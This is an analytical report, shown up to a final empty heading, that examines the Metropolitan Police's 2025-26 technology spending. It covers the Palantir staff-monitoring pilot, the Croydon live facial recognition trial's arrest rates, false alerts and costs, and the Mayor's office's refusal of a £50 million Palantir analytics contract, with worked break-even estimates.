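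Consultation matters for accuracy as well as privacy. The people who fill in rosters know why a shift might change at short notice, and they could have told the Met which odd patterns were innocent. But the Federation complained in *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers* that the Met had not told it about using Palantir's AI, and it warned officers about taking work devices home. If many officers stopped taking them home, the device data from after April would differ from the earlier data, and a change in the number of flags might reflect where officers left their phones.

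The pilot may also have changed during its run. In June, the Home Office was asked in a parliamentary question whether the Met had updated its assessment to cover extensions, changes of scope and additional data. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones replied, in Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026), that the department did not review such assessments or hold the information. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, she said the department did not monitor whether forces had conducted ethical reviews. If the Met did add data midway, it would need to separate the results from before and after the addition to know what each source contributed.

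### The Met's other AI tools by spring 2026

Elsewhere, the Met generally limited AI to administrative tasks that did not involve evidence and was trying operational uses in small pilots, Khan told the Assembly in June, according to Open Council Network's *London Assembly (Mayor's Question Time)* (2026). The tools that the Met or MOPAC mentioned publicly included:

| Tool | Use | Result reported |
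|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition, including a trial in Croydon | Comparing passing faces with a list of wanted people | Contributed to more than 2,000 arrests |
| Retrospective facial recognition | Identifying suspects in CCTV footage | More than 400 offenders identified a month |
| Phone analytics | Examining phones in stalking investigations | No figure |
| Microsoft Copilot | General office work | No figure |

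The Met's April statement, which supplied both figures, also mentioned drones but gave no cost for any of the technology. The 400 monthly identifications could save detectives a lot of time. To estimate how much, MOPAC would need to know how many of those identifications officers would have made anyway, and how long that would have taken.

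## Live facial recognition in Croydon, 2025 to 2026

The Met's trial of fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, south London, is easier to check than the Palantir pilot. The Met publishes a log of its live facial recognition deployments, showing how long each one lasted, how many alerts the software raised and how many people officers arrested. The log doesn't include the number of officers deployed or the cost, so it shows very little about value for money.

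### How a deployment works

Two accounts describe the process from different angles. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, is a report by a Green Party Assembly member who wants the Met to stop using the technology. For BBC News' *Facial scanning cuts crime at a low cost, Met says*, a reporter walked past the cameras herself. The steps are:

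1. No more than 24 hours beforehand, the Met draws up a watchlist. It can include people wanted by the courts, people who have committed serious crimes, and people under court orders, such as some sex offenders. A superintendent normally has to authorise the deployment.
2. Cameras film the street, and the software turns each face into a biometric template, a set of numbers describing its features.
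3. The software compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
4. If a score reaches the threshold, which the Met sets at 0.64, officers nearby get an alert on their handsets showing the two photographs side by side. Police had added the BBC reporter's photograph to the list, and she scored 0.7. If there is no match, the Met deletes the person's biometric data immediately.
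5. An officer compares the photographs, decides whether to approach the person and tries to confirm who they are.
6. The officer makes an arrest, takes some other action or lets the person go. If the person is on the list because of court conditions, the officer may only check that they are keeping to them.
7. The Met deletes the watchlist.

The score of 0.64 is a cut-off, and does not mean a 64% chance that the two photographs show the same person. A lower cut-off would find more wanted people but also lead officers to stop more people who were wrongly matched. The cut-off has to be strict because of the number of comparisons. On 16 January 2026 the cameras in Croydon captured about 21,000 faces and the watchlist held 16,902 people, which makes about 360 million comparisons. These comparisons produced 17 alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026).

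The Met calls each watchlist bespoke. Garbett suspects that the Met keeps adding names to one base list, and there is some evidence for this in the log. The list for Croydon on 28 January had 17,118 entries, and the next day's list for Dagenham, on the other side of London, had 17,117.

### The trial and its results

The trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reported that the Met, which had previously used vans in Croydon, mounted 15 cameras on lamp posts and other street furniture at either end of North End, the main shopping street. Staff monitored the feeds remotely, which freed the vans for use elsewhere. The cameras ran only while officers were on the street, including facial recognition specialists and neighbourhood teams.

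The Met announced the results on 13 May 2026 in the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition*:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 24 |
| Arrests | 173, or one about every 35 minutes |
| Arrests for breaching court-imposed conditions | 37 |
| Linked offences committed in Croydon | 61% |
| Crime in the area, compared with a year earlier | Down 10.5% |
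| Violence against women and girls, compared with a year earlier | Down 21% |
| False alerts | 1 among more than 470,000 passers-by |

At that rate, the cameras were on for about 101 hours in all, or a little over four hours per deployment.

The log supports the headline rate. From January to March it lists 12 deployments in North End, with 89 arrests in just under 51 hours, or one every 34 minutes. But the totals do not match. In January the Met reported 103 arrests from the first three months, and adding 89 gives 192, not 173. Either the two periods overlap or the log, which doesn't separate fixed cameras from vans, includes some van deployments.

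The rate was also high by London standards. Over the same three months, the log records 269 arrests in about 319 hours elsewhere in the capital, or one every 71 minutes. This fits a claim in the Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that fixed cameras had cut the average time to find a wanted person by more than half compared with vans. But the Met picked Croydon partly because earlier deployments there had gone well, and a good site can matter as much as the type of camera. On 17 July officers in Brixton, presumably using a van, made 16 arrests in just under six hours, or one every 22 minutes. Alternating vans and fixed cameras on the same street would have separated the effect of the camera from that of the site.

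The Met kept using the cameras after the trial, and the results improved. From April to mid-October, police made 149 arrests in North End in about 61 hours of use, or one every 25 minutes, according to the log. If the trial had already caught most of the wanted people who pass through Croydon, the rate should have fallen.

### What became of the people arrested

The May announcement gave no total for charges or convictions, only three people's prison sentences, of four, six and 18 months. In January, the Met said that 193 of the 249 people arrested through facial recognition in Croydon since the start of 2024 (78%) had been charged or cautioned. If the same share applied to the trial, about 134 of the 173 arrests would have led to a charge or caution, which is one for every 45 minutes of camera time.

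Arrests also differ greatly in how much they matter, though each counts as one in the total. In February 2026 the cameras in Croydon identified a registered sex offender. Officers checked his phone and found he was in contact with a child under 16 and had indecent images of children. A court later jailed him for two years, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. In another case, officers arrested a 36-year-old woman who had failed to appear in court over an assault in 2004. Garbett pointed out that she was probably about 15 at the time.

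The 61% figure shows that most of the linked offences were local, which addresses a fair concern that the cameras might mostly catch people passing through who had caused no trouble in Croydon. It doesn't measure how many offences the arrests prevented.

### False alerts and outside testing

One false alert among 470,000 passers-by is a rate of about 0.0002%. That is impressive, but any system with a strict threshold will have a tiny error rate per face, because almost nobody in a shopping street is on a watchlist. The 470,000 probably also counts regular shoppers many times, since the log's figures are estimates of faces seen.

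The share of alerts that are wrong matters more to the person an officer stops. The log lists one false alert among 161 in Croydon from January to March, or 0.6%. It lists another three as true but unconfirmed, presumably because officers never established who the person was. Across London, the Met recorded 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025, or 0.5% of the 2,077 alerts reported in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025).

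Eight of those 10 people were Black, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Officers did not stop four of the 10 and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Other mistakes have delayed people for longer. In February 2024 officers outside London Bridge station held Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to protect young people from knife crime, for 30 minutes after a false match, until he showed them a photograph of his passport.

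The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, ran the main independent test. According to the Metropolitan Police, it examined how accurately the software worked in policing conditions and whether its performance varied by race, age or sex. The Met chose its match threshold after those tests. The laboratory did not assess whether facial recognition was worth its cost. In January the Met promised an evaluation of the Croydon trial's effectiveness "in the coming months", but it appears to have announced the results in May without publishing the evaluation.

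### Whether the cameras reduced crime

The Met has a plausible argument that the cameras reduced crime. If a small number of people commit much of the crime in a town centre, arresting 173 wanted people could prevent many offences, and others might stay away because they know about the cameras. Most of this effect would have to occur while the cameras were off, since they ran for only about 2% of the six months.

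In a December message to residents, the Metropolitan Police credited the cameras with a 17% fall in crime in Croydon town centre. In January it reported a 12% fall in Fairfield ward, and in May a 10.5% fall in "the area". These figures cover different periods and possibly different areas, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But any effect seems to have been weaker over six months than it first appeared.

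Crime in town centres was already falling before the fixed cameras arrived. Croydon was one of 20 London hotspots that received extra policing in the summer of 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Arrests up by a third during Met Police summer crime crackdown*. Crime across the 20 fell by 18% between 30 June and 30 September, according to the Local Democracy Reporting Service's *How the Met’s Safer Summer Streets campaign impacted London*. Some of that improvement may have continued into the autumn regardless of the cameras. The Met had also used facial recognition vans in Croydon during the previous two years, so the earlier year in its comparison already included some facial recognition.

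Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) notes that the Met gave no evidence directly linking the fall to the cameras. The Met could still look for such evidence by using recorded crime figures to compare North End with similar shopping streets that had no fixed cameras, and to check whether offences had moved to nearby roads.

### The cost of an arrest

Nobody can calculate the trial's cost per arrest from published figures. Garbett repeatedly asked the Mayor what live facial recognition costs and how many officers it uses. Khan replied that the Metropolitan Police deploys it as part of wider operations and does not collate specific costs or record the officer hours. The Met gave a different reason for withholding officer numbers when it answered a freedom of information request in 2024, saying they could help criminals by revealing the size of a typical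 team. That concern about publication wouldn't stop MOPAC from using its legal powers to ask for the numbers.

Khan also told Garbett that the Met had never submitted a business case, probably because the spending was not new investment. MOPAC's rule on novel or contentious spending could arguably have required one anyway.

The only published cost for live facial recognition is a 2023 estimate of £500,000 for software and hardware. Spread over the more than 1,700 arrests the Met had made using the technology across London by January 2026, that is less than £300 per arrest. But the estimate predates the Croydon cameras and excludes staff costs. Jake Hurfurt of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said the trial's figures "mask the many officer hours behind each arrest", according to BBC News' *More than 170 arrests in facial recognition trial*.

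A full calculation would be:

**Cost per arrest = (staff at deployments + custody and paperwork + equipment and monitoring) ÷ arrests**

The table applies it to two invented teams. The table's only real figures are the 24 deployments, the 173 arrests and the £30 an hour for a constable, which comes from the Policing Productivity Review.

| | Small team | Large team |
|---|---|---|
| Officers per deployment | 10 | 30 |
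| Hours each, including briefing | 6 | 6 |
| Staff at 24 deployments | £43,200 | £129,600 |
| Custody and paperwork, at 8 officer-hours per arrest | £41,520 | £41,520 |
| Equipment and monitoring | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Total | £134,720 | £221,120 |
| Cost per arrest | £779 | £1,278 |

The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes is therefore a poor measure of cost, because it doesn't account for the number of officers deployed. For 35 minutes of camera time, 10 officers work a combined total of nearly six hours, and 30 officers work more than 17. Including briefings, the small team would spend about eight officer-hours finding each person arrested, and the large team about 25.

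The Met said in January that facial recognition was significantly quicker than tactics such as door-to-door enquiries. This could well be right, since officers can visit an address several times and find nobody in. If finding a wanted person normally takes 30 officer-hours, even the large team saves time, but if it takes 10, only the small one does. The Met has published neither figure.

Some of those arrests would have happened without the cameras. If half would have, the cost of each additional arrest doubles to £1,557 for the small team and £2,556 for the large one, although the Met could fairly deduct what it would have spent finding and processing the people it would have arrested anyway. The share probably varies a lot by type of case. Detectives were presumably already looking for the man wanted for a rape in Croydon that November, but they were much less likely to find the woman who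 had been missing for more than 20 years. The cameras may have made the most difference to the 37 arrests for breaching court conditions, because without a check officers might never have learned of the breach.

### Whether alerts create more work

Facial recognition can also add to the police workload. According to Garratt's July letter, Ian Wiggett, associate director of World Policing Advisory, made this argument to the Budget and Performance Committee in June 2026. Wiggett said that tools such as live facial recognition and automated risk assessment can make policing more efficient but also create work, because people have to follow up the leads and alerts. The committee used Croydon as an example of both effects. The cameras could identify wanted people in real time, but each alert required officers to approach someone, check their identity and, where appropriate, arrest and process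 them.

According to the log, the software in Croydon raised an alert every 19 minutes from January to March. Of the 161 alerts, 89 ended in arrest, 14 in some other outcome and 57 (about a third) in no action, with one unaccounted for. Some of those 57 alerts were for people who turned out to be keeping to their court conditions, and confirming that has some value. The Metropolitan Police reported in 2025, in *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition*, that officers across London had found a breach of conditions 21% of the time.

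Most of the work comes after an arrest, when officers have to take the suspect into custody, interview them and prepare a case file. The Met could reply that it already had to do this work, since the courts or its own detectives wanted most of these people before a camera identified them. That is a good answer on whether the public gets better policing, but it helps less with the budget. An unserved warrant takes almost no staff time until somebody finds the suspect, so a tool that finds more suspects adds to the force's workload that week.

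Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on live facial recognition for the Met and nationally, made the financial case for it to the BBC in July 2025. She said that money was tight and that technology could help the police be "more precise", but she didn't promise smaller teams. On that view, facial recognition helps the Met's existing officers make more arrests. It could be very good value and still contribute nothing to the workforce savings in the March budget.

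In June 2026 Met Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley announced that the force would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December and introduce them faster across London from 2027. He cited Croydon's results, but the arrest rate there may not carry over elsewhere. In the 2026 log, four deployments at Oxford Circus produced an arrest every 93 minutes on average, and five at Marble Arch produced one every 65 minutes. Even if fixed cameras doubled the Oxford Circus rate, arrests there would still be about 46 minutes apart on average.

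New rules could reduce the number of arrests further. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, has promised legislation on how police use the technology, according to Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026). In a reply to Garbett on the London Assembly's website, Comer-Schwartz said the government had been invited to set a "serious harm" threshold for intrusive tools. Theft and similar offences are the most common reason for the Met's facial recognition arrests, so a high threshold could rule out many of these arrests, while each deployment would still need much the same team.

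## The refused Palantir contract and its savings case, March to June 2026

The Met was relying on office work for the technology savings in its budget, although facial recognition could help officers make more arrests. In spring 2026 it tried to buy Unified Operational Analytics (UOA), a Palantir platform that would extend the approach of the workforce-data pilot to criminal intelligence and administration. The first year would have cost £25.3 million and an optional second year £24.8 million, according to Local Government Lawyer's *London Mayor blocks £50m Metropolitan police deal with US tech company Palantir*. Novara Media's *Sadiq Khan Blocks £50m Palantir AI Deal With Met Police* described the contract as the biggest yet in British policing, presumably meaning the biggest AI contract.

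MOPAC refused to approve the Palantir contract on 21 May. Its published objections were mostly about how the Met had chosen the company. The Met replied on 12 June that it had followed a proper process and that UOA would have saved £75.5 million over two years.

### What UOA was meant to do

In the June letter, Jukes wrote that UOA would automate routine work and cut manual research in the Met's "middle and back-office functions". It would also look for patterns across records the Met holds in separate systems, and give investigators a live view of intelligence and crime data. Staff running intelligence operations currently keep logs in Word and Excel and copy information between systems by hand.

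His clearest example was a search for about 50 people across 50 intelligence reports. Ten members of staff now take about eight hours to do this, a total of about 80 staff hours. With UOA, software would run the search and rate the results red, amber or green by risk, and one person would need an hour to deal with them.

The work in the remaining hour would be different. Ten people reading reports may notice things they weren't looking for, while one person with a ranked list depends on the software to rank it correctly. The Met could test this by running both methods on the same reports and comparing what each missed, but Jukes mentioned no such test.

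He also wrote that UOA could cut the analysis of a seized phone from 48 hours to two, which would reduce long backlogs in cases of violence against women and girls. He didn't specify whether someone works for all 48 hours or a machine runs for most of them. If it's mostly machine time, victims would get answers sooner but the Met would save little on staff. The same doubt applies to his claim that UOA could prepare messy data in minutes, a task that takes the Met's data teams three months on average.

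Jukes said experience in other forces suggested that the Met could save about 1,000 hours on each "advanced operation", a term he didn't define. An hour is worth about £22 at the Policing Productivity Review's cost for a mid-grade member of police staff. The table shows how often the Met would have to do each task for the savings from that task alone to cover UOA's first-year price.

| Task | Time saved | Value of that time | Times a year needed to cover £25.3 million |
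|---|---|---|---|
| Searching 50 reports for about 50 people | 79 hours | £1,763 | 14,300 |
| Analysing a seized phone | 46 hours, if all of it is staff time | £1,027 | 24,600 |
| Running an advanced operation | 1,000 hours | £22,320 | 1,130 |

For the intelligence search, that is about 39 searches a day, every day of the year. UOA would have done all these tasks and others, so no single task had to cover the whole price. But Jukes didn't say how often the Met does any of them, so nobody can calculate the £75.5 million from his examples.

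### From approval to refusal

The Met moved quickly. Jukes attached a timeline to his letter. It gives only the Met's side, but MOPAC could easily have contradicted the dates.

On 31 March the Met's executive committee agreed the investment in principle and endorsed a way of buying it. The committee noted that MOPAC would also have to approve UOA, and decided to seek that approval while going ahead. A MOPAC representative attended and, according to Jukes, didn't object. On 2 April the Met sent MOPAC the business case, which MOPAC had requested the day before.

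Met staff had already searched a government framework for suppliers when they briefed the Deputy Mayor on 8 April on how they planned to buy UOA. Two days later, the executive committee approved a contract with the only supplier they had found, on conditions that included a cost between £15 million and £25 million. The eventual first-year price was £25.3 million, slightly above that range.

At that second meeting, MOPAC's representative raised concerns about the pace. The same day, MOPAC took UOA off the agenda for its own investment meeting on 13 April. The Met spent the next two weeks trying to reassure officials. It arranged meetings with NHS England and Bedfordshire Police, which both used Palantir, and with the police's Chief Scientific Adviser. On 24 April it sent MOPAC a 21-page note on subjects including the purchasing route, data security, the expected savings and how the Met could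 leave the contract.

MOPAC responded on 29 April with 49 more questions. The next day the Met sent a revised business case, its external legal advice, and an assessment of affordability and value for money. It answered the 49 questions on 6 May in a 16-page note. Jukes didn't attach the questions or either note to his letter, so outsiders can't tell which answers failed to satisfy MOPAC.

The Deputy Mayor, Kaya Comer-Schwartz, discussed UOA with the Met on 15 May, at a specially arranged meeting that MOPAC had scheduled for 30 minutes. She asked whether the savings were deliverable, what the alternatives were and how the Met would avoid lock-in. After the meeting, the Met expected UOA to go before a mayoral board on 26 May. On 20 May she and Jukes answered the Police and Crime Committee's questions about the workforce-data pilot. The next day she telephoned Jukes to say that a letter refusing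 UOA was on its way.

The Met gave MOPAC a great deal of information, but most of it arrived after the executive committee had chosen Palantir. MOPAC sent its 49 questions 19 days after that decision. The answers could help MOPAC decide whether to accept Palantir, but they came too late to influence which suppliers the Met considered.

The main objections and replies were:

| MOPAC's objection | The Met's reply |
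|---|---|
| The Met did not get its procurement strategy approved | MOPAC attended the key meetings and had the papers from 2 April |
| The Met seriously considered only one supplier | Only one offering on the framework met its needs |
| The process did not show value for money | UOA would save about £25 million more than it cost |
| Paying for both years could harm other budgets | The Met could afford it "with some prioritisation of spend" |
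| The Met could become dependent on Palantir | The contract was for one year, with an optional second |

### Whether MOPAC had to approve the strategy first

Under MOPAC's scheme of delegation, the Deputy Mayor had to approve the procurement strategy for a contract of this size. Khan told the Assembly on 21 May that the Met had carried on without that approval until it asked MOPAC to approve the contract award.

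In her refusal letter, as quoted in Hackney Citizen's *City Hall scraps Met Police deal with Palantir*, Comer-Schwartz told the Commissioner that she had received no acceptable explanation for the missing approval. She regarded it as "a clear and serious breach of the applicable procedural requirements". The London Assembly's *Questions over “clear and serious breach” of procurement rules* (2026) instead applied that phrase to the Met considering only one supplier.

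She later told Assembly members that MOPAC had reminded the Met of the requirement in writing and that she had discussed it with Jukes and the Commissioner, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Warning over job losses at Met Police*. Jukes's timeline doesn't include the reminder, though he noted that it left out a lot of email correspondence.

Jukes rejected the word "breach", partly because readers might think the Met had broken the law. He argued that the dispute was only about whether the Met had complied with MOPAC's scheme of delegation. He cited the MOPAC representative's silence on 31 March and the papers the Met had submitted two days later.

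MOPAC has the better argument on the rule itself. The scheme gives the decision to the Deputy Mayor, so an official's failure to object at a meeting doesn't count as her approval. The Met also knew it needed MOPAC's approval, because its own committee had recorded the requirement. Seeking that approval in parallel could save time only if MOPAC agreed.

But MOPAC could have stopped the purchase much sooner. It knew about the parallel approach from 31 March and had the business case from 2 April, yet it took seven weeks to refuse. During that time it asked the Met for more and more detail about a contract that, by MOPAC's own account, had gone wrong at the start. Jukes suggested changing the executive committee's terms of reference so that MOPAC's representatives would have to speak up if they thought a decision broke the rules.

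### How a framework produced one candidate

The Met looked for suppliers on Back Office Software 2, a framework run by Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying body. A purchase through it works like this:

1. Crown Commercial Service advertises for suppliers and checks those that apply. For this framework it received 135 tenders, 91 of them from small and medium-sized firms, and set no limit on the number of places.
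2. It scores the tenders, in this case giving quality 80% of the marks and price 20%.
3. A public body that needs software writes a specification and compares it with what suppliers on the framework offer.
4. The public body either awards a contract directly or asks suitable suppliers to compete for it.

These details come from Crown Commercial Service's *Back Office Software 2* (2025), the official award notice. Suppliers compete under this system mainly for a place on the list. Crown Commercial Service concluded the framework in February 2025, more than a year before the Met's executive considered UOA. The scoring could show that Palantir was a suitable supplier to government, but not that it would provide UOA better or more cheaply than other suppliers.

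The Met chose a direct award after what Jukes called a "supplier-agnostic desk-based assessment", in which staff compared written offerings with the specification without favouring any firm. They found one that fitted, which Jukes attributed to the specialised specification. The Met wanted a supplier that could quickly provide data integration, advanced analytics and AI, with engineers based in the UK and secure data centres under UK control.

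The pilot probably reduced competition further. Jukes wrote that Palantir's speed in the pilot was "why we were ambitious in designing the requirements for UOA". Staff could have assessed every supplier impartially and still found only Palantir suitable, because the Met had based its expectations on Palantir's performance in the pilot.

The choice of framework may have mattered too. Crown Commercial Service set it up for software such as payroll, accounting, human resources and customer records. It also covers integration software, which reasonably describes part of UOA. But the notice doesn't mention criminal intelligence or phone analysis, so a firm that specialises in those might not have applied for a place. Jukes said the Met had taken legal advice throughout and worked closely with Crown Commercial Service.

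He also warned that it would be "concerning" if MOPAC thought government frameworks were an unsuitable way to buy, given that the Met uses them for energy, vehicles and software licences. The published extracts from Comer-Schwartz's letter contain no such general objection. MOPAC later approved the pilot's 12-month continuation, which Stotles records as a direct award to Palantir under the same framework. MOPAC had complained that the Met hadn't tested the market for UOA, a much larger purchase.

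The Met could have done so without abandoning the framework, since the rules allowed a further competition among the framework's suppliers. It could also have asked firms outside the framework what they could provide and at what price. Jukes gave urgency as the reason for not doing so, yet in the same letter he proposed that a new purchase should take no more than three months. A purchase begun on 31 March could therefore have finished by the end of June, less than six weeks after MOPAC's refusal.

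Palantir might still have won a competition. Jukes said US rivals had only recently begun to launch in the UK and their offers were immature, and he hoped British firms would come forward in the coming years. But a supplier that expects rival bids has more reason to keep its price down, even if no good bids arrive.

The Met originally told MOPAC that UOA would cost between £15 million and £25 million a year, and after talks with Palantir the figure rose to the top of that range, according to The Independent's *Met Police warns of reduced officer numbers after mayor blocks Palantir deal* (2026). Jukes said the Met had clarified the pricing and believed it was competitive, but he had no rival bid to compare it with. At £15 million a year, two years would have cost £20.1 million less than Palantir's price, almost as much as the net saving the Met expected from the whole project. UOA may never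 have been available for £15 million a year, but MOPAC had no way of finding out.

### Palantir's values

Before MOPAC made its decision, a spokesperson for Khan had said that he would generally be uneasy about public money going to companies that "act contrary to London's values", according to Hackney Citizen. This gave people reason to suspect another motive for the refusal, because Palantir had been criticised for its work with the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement.

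Khan was more careful on 21 May, when he told the Assembly that the Procurement Act 2023 and related law prevent public bodies from "picking and choosing" suppliers and limit the grounds for excluding them. By his own account, he couldn't lawfully have rejected Palantir simply because he disliked its values. City Hall sources told Hackney Citizen that he planned to raise with ministers whether ethics should count in procurement, which suggests he didn't think the law already let him weigh ethics freely.

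A buyer could arguably consider a supplier's reputation where it poses a risk to the contract. If Londoners distrusted Palantir so much that they stopped giving information to the police, for example, UOA would produce worse intelligence. The Met's 21-page note to MOPAC covered how the controversy around its supplier affected public trust. Assessing that risk is different from penalising a company for its founders' politics or its other customers, though an official who disapproved of the company might find it hard to separate the two.

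Palantir argued in the High Court that MOPAC had unlawfully considered the company's values and ethics, which MOPAC denied, according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived ‘values’* (2026). They settled in October, before the trial, so the court did not rule on the claim. In a joint statement quoted in Prinsley's *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir’s ‘values’* (2026), MOPAC said its decision "was not based on Palantir's values or ethics". It accepted that reporting of the spokesperson's comment could have created the wrong impression. Koopman's *Khan climbdown* (2026) reported that MOPAC's stated reasons were governance, affordability and value for money.

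The settlement is weak evidence about MOPAC's motives, because both sides had an interest in ending the case. MOPAC's actions are better evidence. Its procedural objection was real and would have applied to any supplier. It later approved continuing the pilot with Palantir, but by then the company was already threatening to sue.

### The forecast and its break-even point

None of the published extracts from the refusal letter challenges the Met's savings forecast. Comer-Schwartz wrote that the Met's process had "not ensured, or demonstrated, value for money", which is a criticism of the evidence. UOA could still have been a good buy. The Met's first response was that failing to introduce new technology was "the opposite of value for money", and three weeks later Jukes published figures to support that view. Combined with the contract prices, they give:

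| | Year one | Year two | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract price | £25.3 million | £24.8 million | £50.1 million |
| Forecast savings | £27.3 million | £48.2 million | £75.5 million |
| Net gain | £2.0 million | £23.4 million | £25.4 million |
| Share of forecast savings needed to break even | 93% | 51% | 66% |

Over two years, UOA would have paid for itself if the Met had achieved about 66% of the savings it expected (the price divided by the forecast savings). That leaves a fair amount of room for error. If the forecast was sound, a return of £1.51 for every pound spent would have been good.

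Nearly all of the gain, however, was forecast for the second year. In the first, the Met would have lost money if savings had fallen more than 7% short of the target. Jukes presented the project as part of the answer to the Met's £30 million budget gap for 2026-27. The forecast savings of £27.3 million would have covered most of that gap if the Met had already budgeted for the contract, but UOA would have closed only £2 million of it if the Met still had to find the money to pay Palantir.

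The March budget included up to £30 million for innovative technology, and UOA's first year would have used 84% of that. Comer-Schwartz wasn't satisfied that the Met could pay for both years without an unacceptable effect on other budgets. Jukes answered that it was affordable with some prioritisation, which also implies that the Met would have had to spend less on other things.

Jukes described the £25 million as a saving "after investment costs", but it is almost exactly the forecast savings minus the contract price. It therefore leaves out training, redundancy payments, data preparation and the time of the Met's own technical staff, unless the Met had already deducted these from the forecast. If these costs had come to £5 million over two years, the share of the forecast savings needed to break even would have risen from 66% to 73%.

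Government technology programmes have often fallen well short of such targets. The Home Office programme that ended in 2019-20 reported 27% of its target benefits. That programme was much broader than UOA, so the comparison is a rough one, but it gives an idea of what a bad outcome could cost:

| Share of forecast savings achieved | Two-year savings | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £75.5 million | £25.4 million gain |
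| 80% | £60.4 million | £10.3 million gain |
| 66% | £50.1 million | Break-even |
| 50% | £37.8 million | £12.4 million loss |
| 27% | £20.4 million | £29.7 million loss |

The Met could have limited its losses by declining the second year. If it had achieved half the expected savings in year one and then stopped, it would have lost about £11.7 million. But a slow first year doesn't always mean a project has failed, and the Met would have had to decide on the extension before it knew whether it would achieve the much larger savings forecast for year two.

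The forecast also compares UOA only with carrying on as before. A proper appraisal would include other options, such as a cheaper supplier, a smaller contract covering only intelligence searches, or more money for the data platform the Met was already building. Jukes said the Met's own platform would take several years to match some of what UOA offered, but he gave no costs or savings for any alternative. The two sides disagreed mainly over this comparison, with the Met arguing that UOA was much better than nothing and MOPAC wanting evidence that it was the best use of £50 million.

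### What a three-month delay would have done

The first year's net gain would have been so small that a 27-day delay in the savings would have eliminated it, assuming the savings arrived evenly at about £2.3 million a month.

The savings would probably have grown over the year as the Met connected more data and staff learned to use the system. The rise in the forecast from £27.3 million to £48.2 million suggests that the Met expected such growth. A delay would then reduce the year's savings by more than if they were the same every month, because the months lost are the most productive ones at the end. In the table, the Met pays Palantir for the full year but the savings start three months late. In the gradual case, monthly savings rise in a straight line from zero.

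| Year one | On time | Three months late, even savings | Three months late, gradual savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | £27.3 million | £20.5 million | £15.4 million |
| Contract price | £25.3 million | £25.3 million | £25.3 million |
| Net result | £2.0 million gain | £4.8 million loss | £9.9 million loss |

If the whole contract had started three months late, the Met would also have paid less that year. Assuming equal monthly payments of about £2.1 million, it would have gained £1.5 million if the savings had arrived evenly, or lost £3.6 million if they had built up gradually.

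The financial year had already begun, on 1 April, when MOPAC refused the contract on 21 May. Even if MOPAC had approved UOA that day and the software had worked by 1 June, only ten months of the year would have remained. The Met would have needed to save £2.7 million a month from the outset to reach £27.3 million by the end of March. Jukes may have used "year one" to mean the first 12 months of the contract. In that case, some of the savings would have fallen in 2027-28, too late for the budget that UOA was supposed to help balance.

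The Met had some reason for its optimism, because it had seen Palantir combine its staff data within three months. UOA was a bigger job, involving criminal intelligence, evidence from phones and many more users. The Met could have cut staff only once it was confident that the new methods worked.

### How much of the saving was cash

Jukes called the £75.5 million "total productivity and efficiency savings". He didn't split it into cashable savings and staff time freed for other work, although only cashable savings would have helped close the budget gap.

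He gave only one clue in his letter, that UOA would have delivered about 500 of the 1,150 full-time post cuts the Met had to make by March 2027. The payroll saving depends on the cost of each post. The Policing Productivity Review's cost figures are from 2023 and cover the whole country, so they are probably low for London in 2026. The March budget implies a higher cost of about £74,300 a year per post, if the £85.4 million of workforce savings planned for 2027-28 all came from cutting 1,150 posts.

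| Basis for the annual cost of a post | Saving from 500 posts | Share of the £48.2 million forecast for year two | After paying £24.8 million for UOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-grade police staff, £36,505 | £18.3 million | 38% | £6.5 million loss |
| Constable, £52,548 | £26.3 million | 55% | £1.5 million gain |
| Implied by the March budget, £74,300 | £37.1 million | 77% | £12.3 million gain |

Even on the highest estimate, the 500 posts account for only about three-quarters of the second year's £48.2 million savings. The other £11 million or more would have had to come from other spending cuts, such as lower overtime or cancelling old software, or else it was the value of freed time. To save the full amount from the posts alone, the Met would have had to save £96,400 on each.

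The savings case looks weaker still in the first year. If the 500 people left at a steady rate over 12 months, the Met would save an average of about half a year's pay per person. On the highest estimate, that comes to £18.6 million, £6.7 million less than the contract price. UOA could therefore have delivered all its promised job cuts and still added to spending in its first year, unless it also saved money in other ways.

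The time saved would have been valuable, since detectives who got phone evidence in two hours might charge a violent suspect sooner. Jukes counted such operational benefits separately from the £75.5 million. But he also wrote that UOA would allow the Met either to remove staff or to move them to higher-value work, and he gave no figures for how many would leave and how many would move.

### The evidence from other forces

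Jukes cited Bedfordshire, Leicestershire and Hertfordshire as forces that had seen significant benefits, without giving results for any of them. Palantir told Hackney Citizen that in a single year its software had helped to identify 1,000 women in Bedfordshire whose partners had a history of domestic violence. A scheme known as Clare's Law allows police to warn people about a partner's past. Palantir also said the software had helped to catch a gang in Luton that stole £700,000 from cash machines.

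Warning 1,000 women could prevent serious violence. But to judge how much the software contributed, MOPAC would need to know how many women Bedfordshire Police identified in earlier years and whether the force also put more staff on the work. Neither example shows a force spending less. Much of the outside assurance that the Met arranged for MOPAC came from organisations that had already chosen Palantir, so they knew the product well but had a reason to defend their choice.

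MOPAC had more information than the public does. The 21-page note covered the savings in detail, including how deliverable they were, and the Met followed it with a separate value-for-money assessment. These documents may contain the volumes, staff numbers and assumptions missing from Jukes's letter. Comer-Schwartz evidently still had questions after receiving them, because she was asking on 15 May how deliverable the savings were.

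### The cost of leaving

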